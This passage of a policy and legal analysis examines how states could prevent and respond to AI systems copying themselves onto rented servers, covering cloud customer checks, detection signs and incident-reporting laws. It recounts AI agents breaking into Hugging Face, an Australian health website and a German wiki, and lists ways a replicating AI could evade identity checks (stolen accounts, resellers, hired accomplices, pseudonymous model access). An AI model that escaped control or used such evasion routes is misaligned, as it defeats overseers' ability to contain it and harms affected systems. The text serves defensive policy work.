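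Few governments seem well prepared. In a RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no common framework for detecting loss of control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They considered firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warned that containment may fail if a system gains significant resources before anyone notices. They recommended that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly.

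In April 2025, Chinese President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response for AI, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

A plan for responding to AI replication would need to specify who decides that an emergency exists and who may order each kind of shutdown. It should list contacts at cloud companies and foreign police forces who can be reached at night, and explain how to send them a technical description of the model's files. Officials would also have to work out what they are dealing with. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND report (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior American officials facing a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants' most pressing need was to find out who or what was behind the attack.

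If copies had already spread around the world, the remaining options would be very bad. Another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), examines three that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice.

A state could try to shut down an AI that has replicated by exploding nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the Earth's land about 150. Buildings would weaken the pulse, and data centres might be particularly well shielded. The attack could also cripple power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake it for the start of a war.

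Another option is to shut down the internet. This would be very difficult technically, would disrupt essential services and would probably be incomplete, because the network has so many alternative routes. The last option is to release specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue one. Vermeer considers this more targeted but speculative, since these programs might also get out of control.

Vermeer's paper shows that a state cannot excuse weak containment by promising to deal with the consequences later. It does not show that officials would be helpless against a few copies on rented servers, because Vermeer deliberately chose an extreme case, an AI that threatens humanity or the survival of the American government, and left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres.

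In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) surveyed 24 US-based specialists about 11 categories of legal measures and also found limited optimism that the measures were feasible. But the survey took place in early 2025, before companies had shown that they could adopt many containment measures within weeks.

### Company safeguards as a legal minimum

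OpenAI and Anthropic described new safeguards in August 2026. Both isolate risky tests more strictly, restrict internet access, monitor models during training and testing, and tell staff or software to stop a run that crosses a boundary. Both also say they have tightened access to model weights.

A regulator could reasonably make these shared measures the minimum for frontier developers. Article 3 takes account of available techniques and their cost. Two competitors have shown that the techniques exist, and OpenAI has roughly estimated the cost of monitoring. Another frontier developer would struggle to argue that it could not adopt the same measures.

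However, the regulator should base the rule on what an inspector sees several companies doing, rather than simply copy the companies' announcements into law. Unlike the European standard in Pulp Mills, the announcements are companies' accounts of their own work, and some of that work was unfinished in August, when OpenAI was still moving many tasks to the new environments and Anthropic was still reviewing some high-risk training. Companies might also announce fewer improvements if each one automatically became a legal duty.

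The minimum should depend on risk. A university that trains a small model to classify birdsong does not need 24-hour monitoring, but a start-up that tests a model's hacking skills with its safeguards off does, even if it has only ten employees. The figures would also need regular revision, because OpenAI's 30-minute limits may suit today's models but be far too long for the next ones.

Even full compliance might not prevent an escape. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said it was impossible to fix every flaw that a creative AI might exploit. The safeguards the two companies announced deal almost entirely with their own systems and contractors. The law should therefore also require developers, after an escape, to give cloud companies and foreign authorities whatever they need to recognise the model's files and shut down the copies.

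## Customer checks by cloud providers

Cloud companies do not normally look inside the machines they rent out, so they may be unable to find an escaped model even if they receive a technical description of it. They do know who opened each account, how the customer pays and how much computing power the customer uses. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require them to verify this information and act on it.

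Egan and Heim (2023) set out the most detailed design, adapted from banking, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Heim and colleagues (2024) later argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that cloud companies should be legally required to secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules.

Egan and Heim designed their customer-check scheme to identify developers who train very large models, and it doesn't cover the running of finished ones. One footnote, however, is more relevant to autonomous replication than most of the scheme. In it, they describe a hypothetical AI model that acts like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They write that providers should therefore make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity.

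### From opening an account to losing it

The provider would first establish who the customer is. Egan and Heim propose that it collect a company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number, and check them against government registries. A registry shows only that the company exists, so the provider should also contact the company using details it has found independently. Otherwise an AI system could pose as a real firm.

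The provider would then identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The American definition that Egan and Heim use covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. An AI system might register a shell company online, but the company would fail this check unless a living person owned or controlled it.

Providers can also use payment to confirm a customer's identity. A transfer from a bank account in the customer's own name is good evidence because the bank has already checked the account holder. A prepaid card or a cryptocurrency wallet is much weaker evidence. Egan and Heim suggest that customers who cannot explain where their money comes from could lose access.

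Once the account is open, the provider would check whether the customer is using the machines for the stated purpose. It would also record who rented which machine and when, and keep those records after the account closes. If investigators find a copy of the AI on one machine, they could use the records to identify other machines the same customer rented.

Providers would report suspicious cases to a public authority, but existing proposals for reporting are too slow for this. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that providers report each customer's total computing use twice a year. That may be enough to enforce export limits, but a report of suspected replication would have to arrive within hours, before the AI copies itself many more times.

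The last step is suspension, which Egan and Heim would let the government order. Before shutting down a machine, the provider should save an image of its disk and memory, because deleting the machine would destroy evidence of where the AI copy came from and where it went next. If the evidence for suspension is weak, the provider could instead block outgoing traffic and ask the customer to verify their identity again, which would do much less harm to a legitimate customer such as a hospital.

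### How much computing one copy uses

*Near-Term Verification Methods* gives a formula from Heim and colleagues for a customer's total computing. The provider multiplies a chip's peak speed by the share of that speed in use, the number of seconds and the number of chips.

Suppose a copy runs on eight accelerators, the specialised processors used for AI. Each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that peak. In a 30-day month, which has about 2.6 million seconds, the copy performs 8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 million, or roughly 8 × 10²¹ operations. The higher of the two common thresholds for training, 10²⁶ operations, is about 12,000 times that monthly total, so the copy would take about a thousand years to reach it.

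Egan and Heim propose warnings at 50% and 80% of their threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶, one copy would trigger the first warning after five centuries, and lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would shorten that to about 50 years. No realistic threshold would solve this, because one low enough to catch a single copy would also catch small businesses that run chatbots.

The bill for running the copy is easier to notice. At $2 an hour per accelerator, the copy costs about $11,500 a month, and a small model that fits on one accelerator costs about $1,400. Someone has to pay this every month, or the copy has to hide the charges in someone else's bill.

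A KYC scheme for replication should therefore check the identity of anyone who rents even one data-centre accelerator, and keep the heavier checks for large customers. Egan and Heim suggest a similar scheme, with light checks for all cloud customers and full due diligence for those above the threshold. Limiting the light checks to customers who rent accelerators would spare the many people who only rent space for a website. A student who needs an accelerator for a course could show an identity document and a bank card.

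### Behaviour that might give a copy away

Identity checks will miss some copies, so providers would also have to look for unusual behaviour. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public and commercial data, considers traces in infrastructure the most promising evidence for anyone with access to the right data. It mentions billing anomalies and network traffic to companies that sell access to models. A provider could look for several other signs without reading a customer's files.

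| Sign | Why a copy might show it | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Someone opens the account from a server at another cloud company | An existing copy is preparing a new home | Many firms automate their purchases |
| A new account rents accelerators within minutes | The copy has no other use for the account | A start-up is trying out the service |
| Several accounts with different owners share a payment method | One system is using several identities | An accountant pays for several clients |
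| A large download comes first, then weeks of steady use | The copy fetches its weights and runs them | A business is running an open-weight model |
| The machine probes strangers' servers for flaws | The copy is looking for its next host | A security company is doing authorised tests |

Customer checks have a serious weakness because suspicious activity can have innocent explanations. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) expresses doubt that even heavy misuse would stand out from ordinary customers' use of AI models. A single copy of an AI would be even harder to notice.

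If ten of a provider's 100,000 accelerator customers are unauthorised copies, a filter that catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers would produce about 1,000 false alarms. More than 99% of the flagged customers would be innocent. The provider could reasonably ask all of them to confirm their identity, but not suspend them all. Probing strangers' servers, however, is rare and harmful enough to justify blocking the traffic at once.

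### Ways around the checks

Stolen accounts are probably the easiest way around an identity check, because the account's owner has already passed it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face collected passwords and keys, some of which could be for cloud services. A large company might overlook an extra $11,500 on its monthly bill, so providers could limit the damage by capping spending by default and asking the owner to confirm the first time an account rents accelerators.

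Resellers rent machines in bulk and sublet them, so the original provider deals only with the reseller. The law would have to give resellers the same duties as providers, and let the provider inspect their checks and cut off resellers that do not carry them out. Egan and Heim also propose that providers ask about sublessors where relevant.

A human accomplice can pass every check with a genuine passport. The accomplice may not know they are helping an AI system if it has hired them as a freelancer to open an account for what looks like an ordinary business. Know-your-customer checks are still useful in these cases because they identify a person whom the police can question and a court can order to stop.

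Some agents may not need to rent accelerators. *Signals in the Noise* points out that an agent could instead pay a commercial provider for access to a model, which it can do under a pseudonym, and never hold any weights. It would then need only a small, cheap server for its harness and instructions. The provider could cut it off only if it realised the customer was an AI agent. Companies that sell access to their most capable models should therefore check customers too.

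KYC rules do not apply to privately owned machines, including those that an AI system breaks into. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud billing records do not cover computing on a company's own premises. KYC is likely to become less useful as replication moves to the cheaper, more accessible hardware that Air and colleagues warn about.

Customers can also evade a threshold by splitting their computing among several providers, but this gains them little where every provider checks identity from the first accelerator rented. To find one customer behind several accounts, providers would have to compare records, which American competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

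Privacy is the strongest objection to making providers inspect customers' data. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which is designed so that they cannot see that data. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in a Harvard law journal, considers whether governments could make providers access and disclose far more than billing and usage data. A state could require identity checks and traffic monitoring without requiring this access. It would lose the ability to recognise a model's files directly, but that ability is of limited value because a system that alters its files slightly would no longer match a simple digital fingerprint.

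### What banks' experience suggests

Banks have done most of these customer checks for decades. American law requires them to identify customers and beneficial owners, look more closely at risky ones, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity. They check every account holder, however small the account, and separately report large cash transactions. Because the bank rules cover small accounts, they are a better model for preventing AI replication than a scheme that applies only above a training-compute threshold.

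Financial crime rules, which include customer checks, are expensive to comply with. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that compliance cost financial institutions $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. A scheme for accelerators would have far fewer customers to check. Egan and Heim expect low costs, but they assume a threshold that only a handful of frontier developers would cross, so that expectation does not apply to checks on everyone who rents an accelerator.

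Anti-money-laundering controls have produced modest results for the money spent on them. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized well under 1% of criminal proceeds passing through the financial system. Stopping a similar share of AI copies would be nearly worthless, because the remaining copies could make more. But a copy is more exposed than laundered money in one respect, because it has to keep running on the provider's machines and paying for them, while a launderer can move the money on and close the account.

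Soon after banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers began splitting their payments into smaller ones to avoid the reports, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. Others used shell companies to hide their identities. The United States introduced a register of beneficial owners in 2024, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the country, so a cloud provider cannot rely on it to identify who owns an American shell company.

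Regulators did not enforce the American bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Then a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. A state that copied the banking rules without the penalties could expect few cloud providers to comply at first, and would fail the vigilance part of the Pulp Mills test.

### American rules and proposals

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud companies. The rules drew partly on an executive order that President Trump signed on 19 January 2021 to stop foreign hackers from using American servers. Providers would have needed a written programme for identifying foreign customers, and their foreign resellers would have had similar duties, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial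 Intelligence*.

Providers would also have had to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. They could not have avoided this duty by ignoring warning signs, because "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains.

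The identity checks would have suited replication fairly well, since they did not depend on a training threshold. The reporting duty would not have, because it applied to training and not to running a finished copy. The proposal's main weakness was its focus on foreigners, which would have let a system with a stolen American identity avoid the full check. The proposal was also too broad. Slack, Duffy and colleagues noted in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it covered proxy services and the systems that translate web addresses, neither of which could run a large model.

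The department does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. In a legal dispute, the unfinished proposal might count against the United States, since it shows that officials had noticed how easily strangers could rent American servers.

Congress has concentrated on China's access to chips. Under official opinions dating from 2009, renting out computing power did not count as an export, so a Chinese company could rent cloud access to chips it was not allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department control such access. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. In late June, FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519,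 Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). If it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This might remove a legal worry for companies that want to report, but it would not require reluctant companies to do so.

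The department has since acted without waiting for either bill. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, restricts the supply of advanced American chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres must investigate who their customers are and who directly or indirectly owns those customers.

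The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In 2025 the White House equated 26.9 million units with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, so the new threshold is about 760 chips, enough to run 95 copies of an AI system that needs eight chips per copy. Checking whether a customer's parent company is Chinese will also rarely identify an AI system, because it has no headquarters.

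Still, the rule shows that a government can require data centres abroad to investigate their customers as a condition of getting chips. The United States could add a requirement to verify every accelerator customer, from any country. It would need a separate rule for domestic data centres.

### Duties on countries that host data centres

China's 2022 law against telecom and online fraud already requires companies to verify the real identity of customers of any size before providing cloud services, and to restrict or suspend suspicious accounts that fail a further check. The law concerns scams, but an AI copy trying to rent a server in China would face the same identity check.

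India's rules are closer to Egan and Heim's design. Since 2022, its computer emergency response agency has required data centres and cloud companies to record each customer's validated name and address, ownership and reason for hiring the service. The companies must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

The EU does not appear to have an equivalent for customers who rent servers. Its NIS2 directive requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report incidents, and requires companies that register web addresses to have procedures for verifying customers' details. Extending the verification requirement to companies that rent out accelerators would be a fairly small step. Malaysia, which has attracted many new data centres, has required permits since July 2025 for sending advanced American AI chips out of the country. These permits help track where the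 chips are but do not identify who is using them.

Unlike a state with a frontier developer, a host state had no chance to prevent the escape. But if a copy attacks other countries from its data centres, its legal position is close to Albania's in the Corfu Channel case. A report from a provider would give the host state the kind of knowledge that Albania had, and the state would then have to act. If it didn't know about the copy because it had never asked for such reports, its ignorance would be a weak defence.

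It is less certain whether the state must require identity checks in advance. But verifying the people who rent accelerators is a much narrower measure than the network monitoring that the Tallinn experts declined to require, and providers already hold most of the information for billing. A state that hosts large data centres would therefore struggle to argue that the checks are disproportionate, even if it might defend a decision not to monitor traffic.

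Checks in one country can push customers to another. When India introduced its rules, several VPN providers removed their servers from the country and served Indian customers from abroad. Accelerators are much harder to move, but an AI system looking for a place to run can choose any country where they are rented out. Egan and Heim propose an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and names countries that do not meet them. The United States instead says it may restrict imports from, or chip exports to, countries that tolerate evasion of its November rule. Such pressure could spread customer checks quickly, but for now those checks would be designed to find Chinese companies.

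## Mandatory incident reporting

Cloud companies could recognise a runaway model more easily if its developer described it to them, but developers have been slow to report incidents. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The public learned of the 2026 incidents from AI companies, victims, independent researchers and government testers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that several jurisdictions already had reporting laws by then, which suggests that those laws have gaps.

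### Why a government has to ask

A state is responsible for failing to prevent harm only if it knew or should have known of the danger, so a government is unlikely to avoid responsibility by choosing not to find out. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice held that a state's duty to act begins when it learns of, "or should normally have learned of", a serious risk. The judgment concerned a treaty on genocide, so it does not automatically apply to software, but the International Law Commission takes the same approach to foreseeability.

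A government with a few frontier developers on its territory can learn about many escapes by requiring those companies to report them. If it decides not to require reports, it will struggle to show that it could not have known about an escape.

Reports also create a risk for the government that receives them because they are evidence of what it knew, as Albania's close watch was in the Corfu Channel case. An office that collects reports therefore needs the means to respond. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) similarly suggests that states build the capacity to counter threats from AI as well as track them.

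In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gave three purposes for incident reporting: monitoring how AI causes harm, coordinating the response to major incidents and spotting early signs of larger ones. Early warning matters most for replication, because nobody has yet seen an AI system spread freely. A law that requires reports only after a disaster cannot provide that warning.

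### Designing a reporting law

The law must first specify who has to report. California requires reports only from developers above its training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and only for incidents involving models of that size. If outside guesses about its training compute are right, an escape by Claude Opus 4.6 would not have to be reported, however serious it was. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to New York's new rules by calling for independent reporting on open models and AI agents as well, since anyone can run these, often without a frontier developer monitoring them.

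Testing contractors and government testers should also have to report. The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it, which is a good standard to set for companies.

Reporting deadlines normally run from the moment an incident is discovered. If a new copy appeared about every 54 minutes, as in the four-country experiment by Air and colleagues, an unbroken chain would contain about 27 copies after 24 hours, 80 after 72 hours and 400 after 15 days. Copying frequently failed in those tests, so real chains would often break, but they could also branch. A 15-day deadline may be fine for a report on what went wrong, but it is too long to help stop copies that are still spreading.

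A short deadline only works if the first report can be incomplete. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the provider of a model with systemic risk notes which information is missing and supplies it later. The first report of replication should contain whatever helps others find the copies, such as a description of the files, the addresses the copies contacted and any accounts they used.

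Reports should go to a single office that is staffed day and night. After Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI took four days to make the connection. An office that received the victim's report could have asked every frontier developer to check its logs immediately. California sends reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which has experience with emergencies. The law lets officials pass them to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. A state has a separate legal duty to warn other states, which would be hard to meet if the office could not share its reports.

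Companies will want confidentiality, partly because attackers could learn from a detailed report how to break in. California exempts the reports from its public records law and will publish anonymous summaries once a year from 2027. This is reasonable for technical details, but victims should hear about an incident much sooner.

California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million per violation. Latham & Watkins puts the EU's maximum fine for high-risk systems at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the AI Act sets the same ceiling for general-purpose models. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% is $300 million. A company worried about its reputation might well risk a $1 million fine rather than report an incident.

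Serious incidents need to be investigated as well as reported. GovAI recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on what data developers must preserve, and repair plans that officials check are carried out. The EU does not require an outside investigation, although its AI Office has opened one into the Hugging Face incident after finding OpenAI's report insufficient. OpenAI allowed outside researchers to make a brief study, but it falls far short of what an air crash investigator would accept.

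### Would the law cover a copy that harms nobody?

Suppose a frontier model copies its weights to a rented server outside its developer's network. The copy pays for the server and runs for a week without attacking anything before the developer discovers it. A government trying to prevent replication would want to know about this more than almost anything else, but existing laws mostly don't require the developer to report it.

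| Law | Words that decide the case | Deadline | Must the developer report the copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(49) and 55 | An incident that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm | "Without undue delay" | Probably not under the text, but yes under the Commission's guidance |
| California, SB 53 | Exfiltration of weights "that results in death or bodily injury"; loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only if the model also deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way |
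| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | As in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | As in California |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules (2025) | Damage to networks or data above set levels, such as direct losses of 5 million yuan | Four hours for most operators, one for critical infrastructure | No |

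California's definition of a critical safety incident also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The only part of the definition that requires no injury or damage covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

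A model that hid its copying from monitors might meet this description, since the law treats evading a developer's control as one route to catastrophe, but a model that simply found an open connection would not. Officials also seem to read the law narrowly. According to GovAI, they said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. Fischer and Presta think no escape so far has clearly met it.

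The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was better than the final law. It would have required developers to report the "escape of the model weights" if this provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A model copying itself out of its developer's systems would probably have qualified. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

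China does not appear to have a reporting duty written for escaped models. Its general rules require very fast reporting of cybersecurity incidents, but whether they apply depends on the damage. They would cover an escaped copy that shut down a power company, but not one that ran without causing noticeable damage.

The EU's position is the most contested. DLA Piper (2025) lists its four kinds of harm as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. An AI system that quietly copies itself causes none of these. It might use some stolen computing time, but that would be hard to call serious harm to property.

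In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that it may not cover future incidents. Fischer and Presta doubt that even the Hugging Face case met the Act's definition of a reportable incident, because the attack caused none of the listed harms. Either way, whether a company must report an escape seems to depend on what the escaped system damages. This is a poor basis for an early warning system, because whether an escape causes harm can be a matter of luck.

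The European Commission's guidance for general-purpose models suggests that a model's escape to outside servers may be reportable before it causes harm, since the guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The best argument for this reading is that the definition includes indirect harm, which an escaped model could well cause. But the definition requires an incident that "leads to" harm, not one that might, and the guidance does not bind a court. The Commission has also drafted much more detailed guidance on serious incidents, but the law firm Freshfields notes that it applies only to high-risk systems, not to the duty on general-purpose models.

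The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to covering a model that copies itself without causing visible harm. It gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and it lists a model's exfiltration of its own weights as an example of such a breach. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires only that incidents be reported "without undue delay", although Fortune (2026) attributes fixed deadlines of two and 15 days to it.

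The Act may also not cover unreleased models. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that the Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, and that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those still in research and development. If so, the Act might not apply to the kind of internal test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. GovAI recommends that reporting laws expressly include training, evaluation and internal use.

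A law aimed at replication should require developers to report the copying itself. They would report whenever a model's weights left their control without permission, or whenever one of their agents installed any model on a machine without permission. The second condition covers a closed model that installs another company's published weights, as Claude and GPT models did with Qwen's. This rule is also easier to apply than a harm threshold, because staff can usually find out whether files have moved long before they know who was harmed.

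### The Medicare breach in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with figures on Australia's universal health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public medical spending, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) explains that the company's models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. They accessed at least four such sites, and the premier of New South Wales said an OpenAI bot had also accessed a research database at the state's crime statistics bureau (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)).

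OpenAI says it discovered the breach in August. It told the Australian government in mid-September, in an email to a general public inbox. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken too long. OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

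Albanese called the direct implications minor and said the agent had apparently not obtained anyone's personal details. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the information it took has since become public. But the government could not have known in June that the damage was small, and it might have wanted to check its other websites. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reports that the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated systems once it knew of the breach.

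With a 72-hour deadline, the news would have come several weeks earlier, but the deadline would not have shortened the period between June and August, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. Every law that counts its deadline from discovery gives extra time to a company that monitors its agents badly, so a reporting duty needs to be paired with a monitoring duty. California's law would not have helped, because nobody was hurt.

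The government commissioned a rapid review from its own departments and agencies. On 10 November it published 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but kept the full report secret. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Recommendation 3 is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. This is weaker than the mandatory reporting that Albanese and headlines described. But the government has also announced standards that would require rapid notification, and a regulator that could impose significant penalties on companies that fail to notify it. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

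Recommendation 8 is that officials consider changes to the criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit this offence if a model it developed acted harmfully and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would fill a gap. In the United States, for example, the main hacking statute requires intentional access without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta note that nobody clearly fits that description when an AI system acts on its own. It is also unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any Australian law.

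The proposed offence resembles the state's own duty under international law, because both depend on whether reasonable steps were taken. Australia and Britain already use a similar approach against bribery, where a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures. Bot Mutiny quotes remarks in the Guardian by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who supports criminal liability for the people in charge because it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". However, a new offence would make a company's lawyers more nervous about reporting anything.

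Australia was the injured country here, and its law can bind only companies that want to do business there. The duty to prevent the breach fell mainly on the United States, where OpenAI is based. Because no US federal law clearly required OpenAI to report the breach, the US government might have known no more about it than the Australian government did.

### Reporting at the company's discretion

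OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI's leaders knew about this for weeks before the company confirmed it, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI then said it was "past time" to set standards for reporting misaligned behaviour. The company sent the European Commission a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report. The Next Web observes that the incident does not fit neatly into the Code of Practice's categories of security breach and serious harm.

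OpenAI introduced a disclosure process on 16 September and published its first six incident reports under it (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*; Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). This was an improvement, and some of these cases might never have met a legal threshold for reporting. But OpenAI sets any deadlines in such a framework and can change them, and no authority can punish it for missing one. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notifying governments was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

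The White House has tried to get incident reports without a statute. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after a practice form failed to load. President Trump's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose such incidents, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. The task force's instruction has little force if developers face no legal consequence for ignoring it.

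Other governments with frontier expertise have similar gaps. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) suggests that Congress could create a reporting regime. He blames the recent escapes on faulty test environments rather than on models outsmarting the people running them. If he is right, reporting is more useful, because other companies can fix the same fault once they hear about it.

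### Near misses, overload and self-incrimination

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as when a firewall blocks an attempt to copy a model's weights. Aviation shows why such events are worth reporting. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to pass the warning to other airlines.

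The United States set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots and others send their reports to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

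AI companies also learned about similar faults separately. If Anthropic had noticed and reported its first break-in in April, OpenAI and Google might have checked their own test environments before the summer. GovAI recommends including near misses in mandatory reporting regimes, and Australia's Recommendation 4 asks the government to explore ways to support near-miss reporting. Rules under the EU's AI Act list near-miss data as something a provider may need to include when reporting a serious incident, but this does not help if no serious incident occurs.

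The number of reports would depend largely on what the law counts as one event. Agents constantly attempt things they shouldn't, and requiring a report for each attempt would overwhelm officials and make the important reports hard to find. A sensible law would treat all the activity on OpenAI's message board in July as one event, however many agents took part. Anthropic's search of its test records found only six runs with break-ins, a number any competent office could handle.

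The law could therefore set different deadlines. A developer would phone as soon as staff suspected an unauthorised copy, and report an actual one within 24 hours. It would have 72 hours to report a break-in to someone else's system that involved no copying. Blocked attempts to obtain weights, rent servers or leave a test environment could go into a monthly summary, with full details only for new methods. An error such as a model filling in the wrong visa form should also go in the summary, unless it keeps happening.

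Fear of self-incrimination is harder to deal with. In the United States, a company has no constitutional right to refuse to incriminate itself, although its employees do. In 1996, the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had violated a businessman's right to a fair trial by using answers that inspectors had compelled him to give. A state can therefore usually demand reports, but may not always be able to use them to prosecute individuals. The practical problem is greater than the legal one, because a company that expects punishment can investigate less, record less and decide that an odd event was not an incident.

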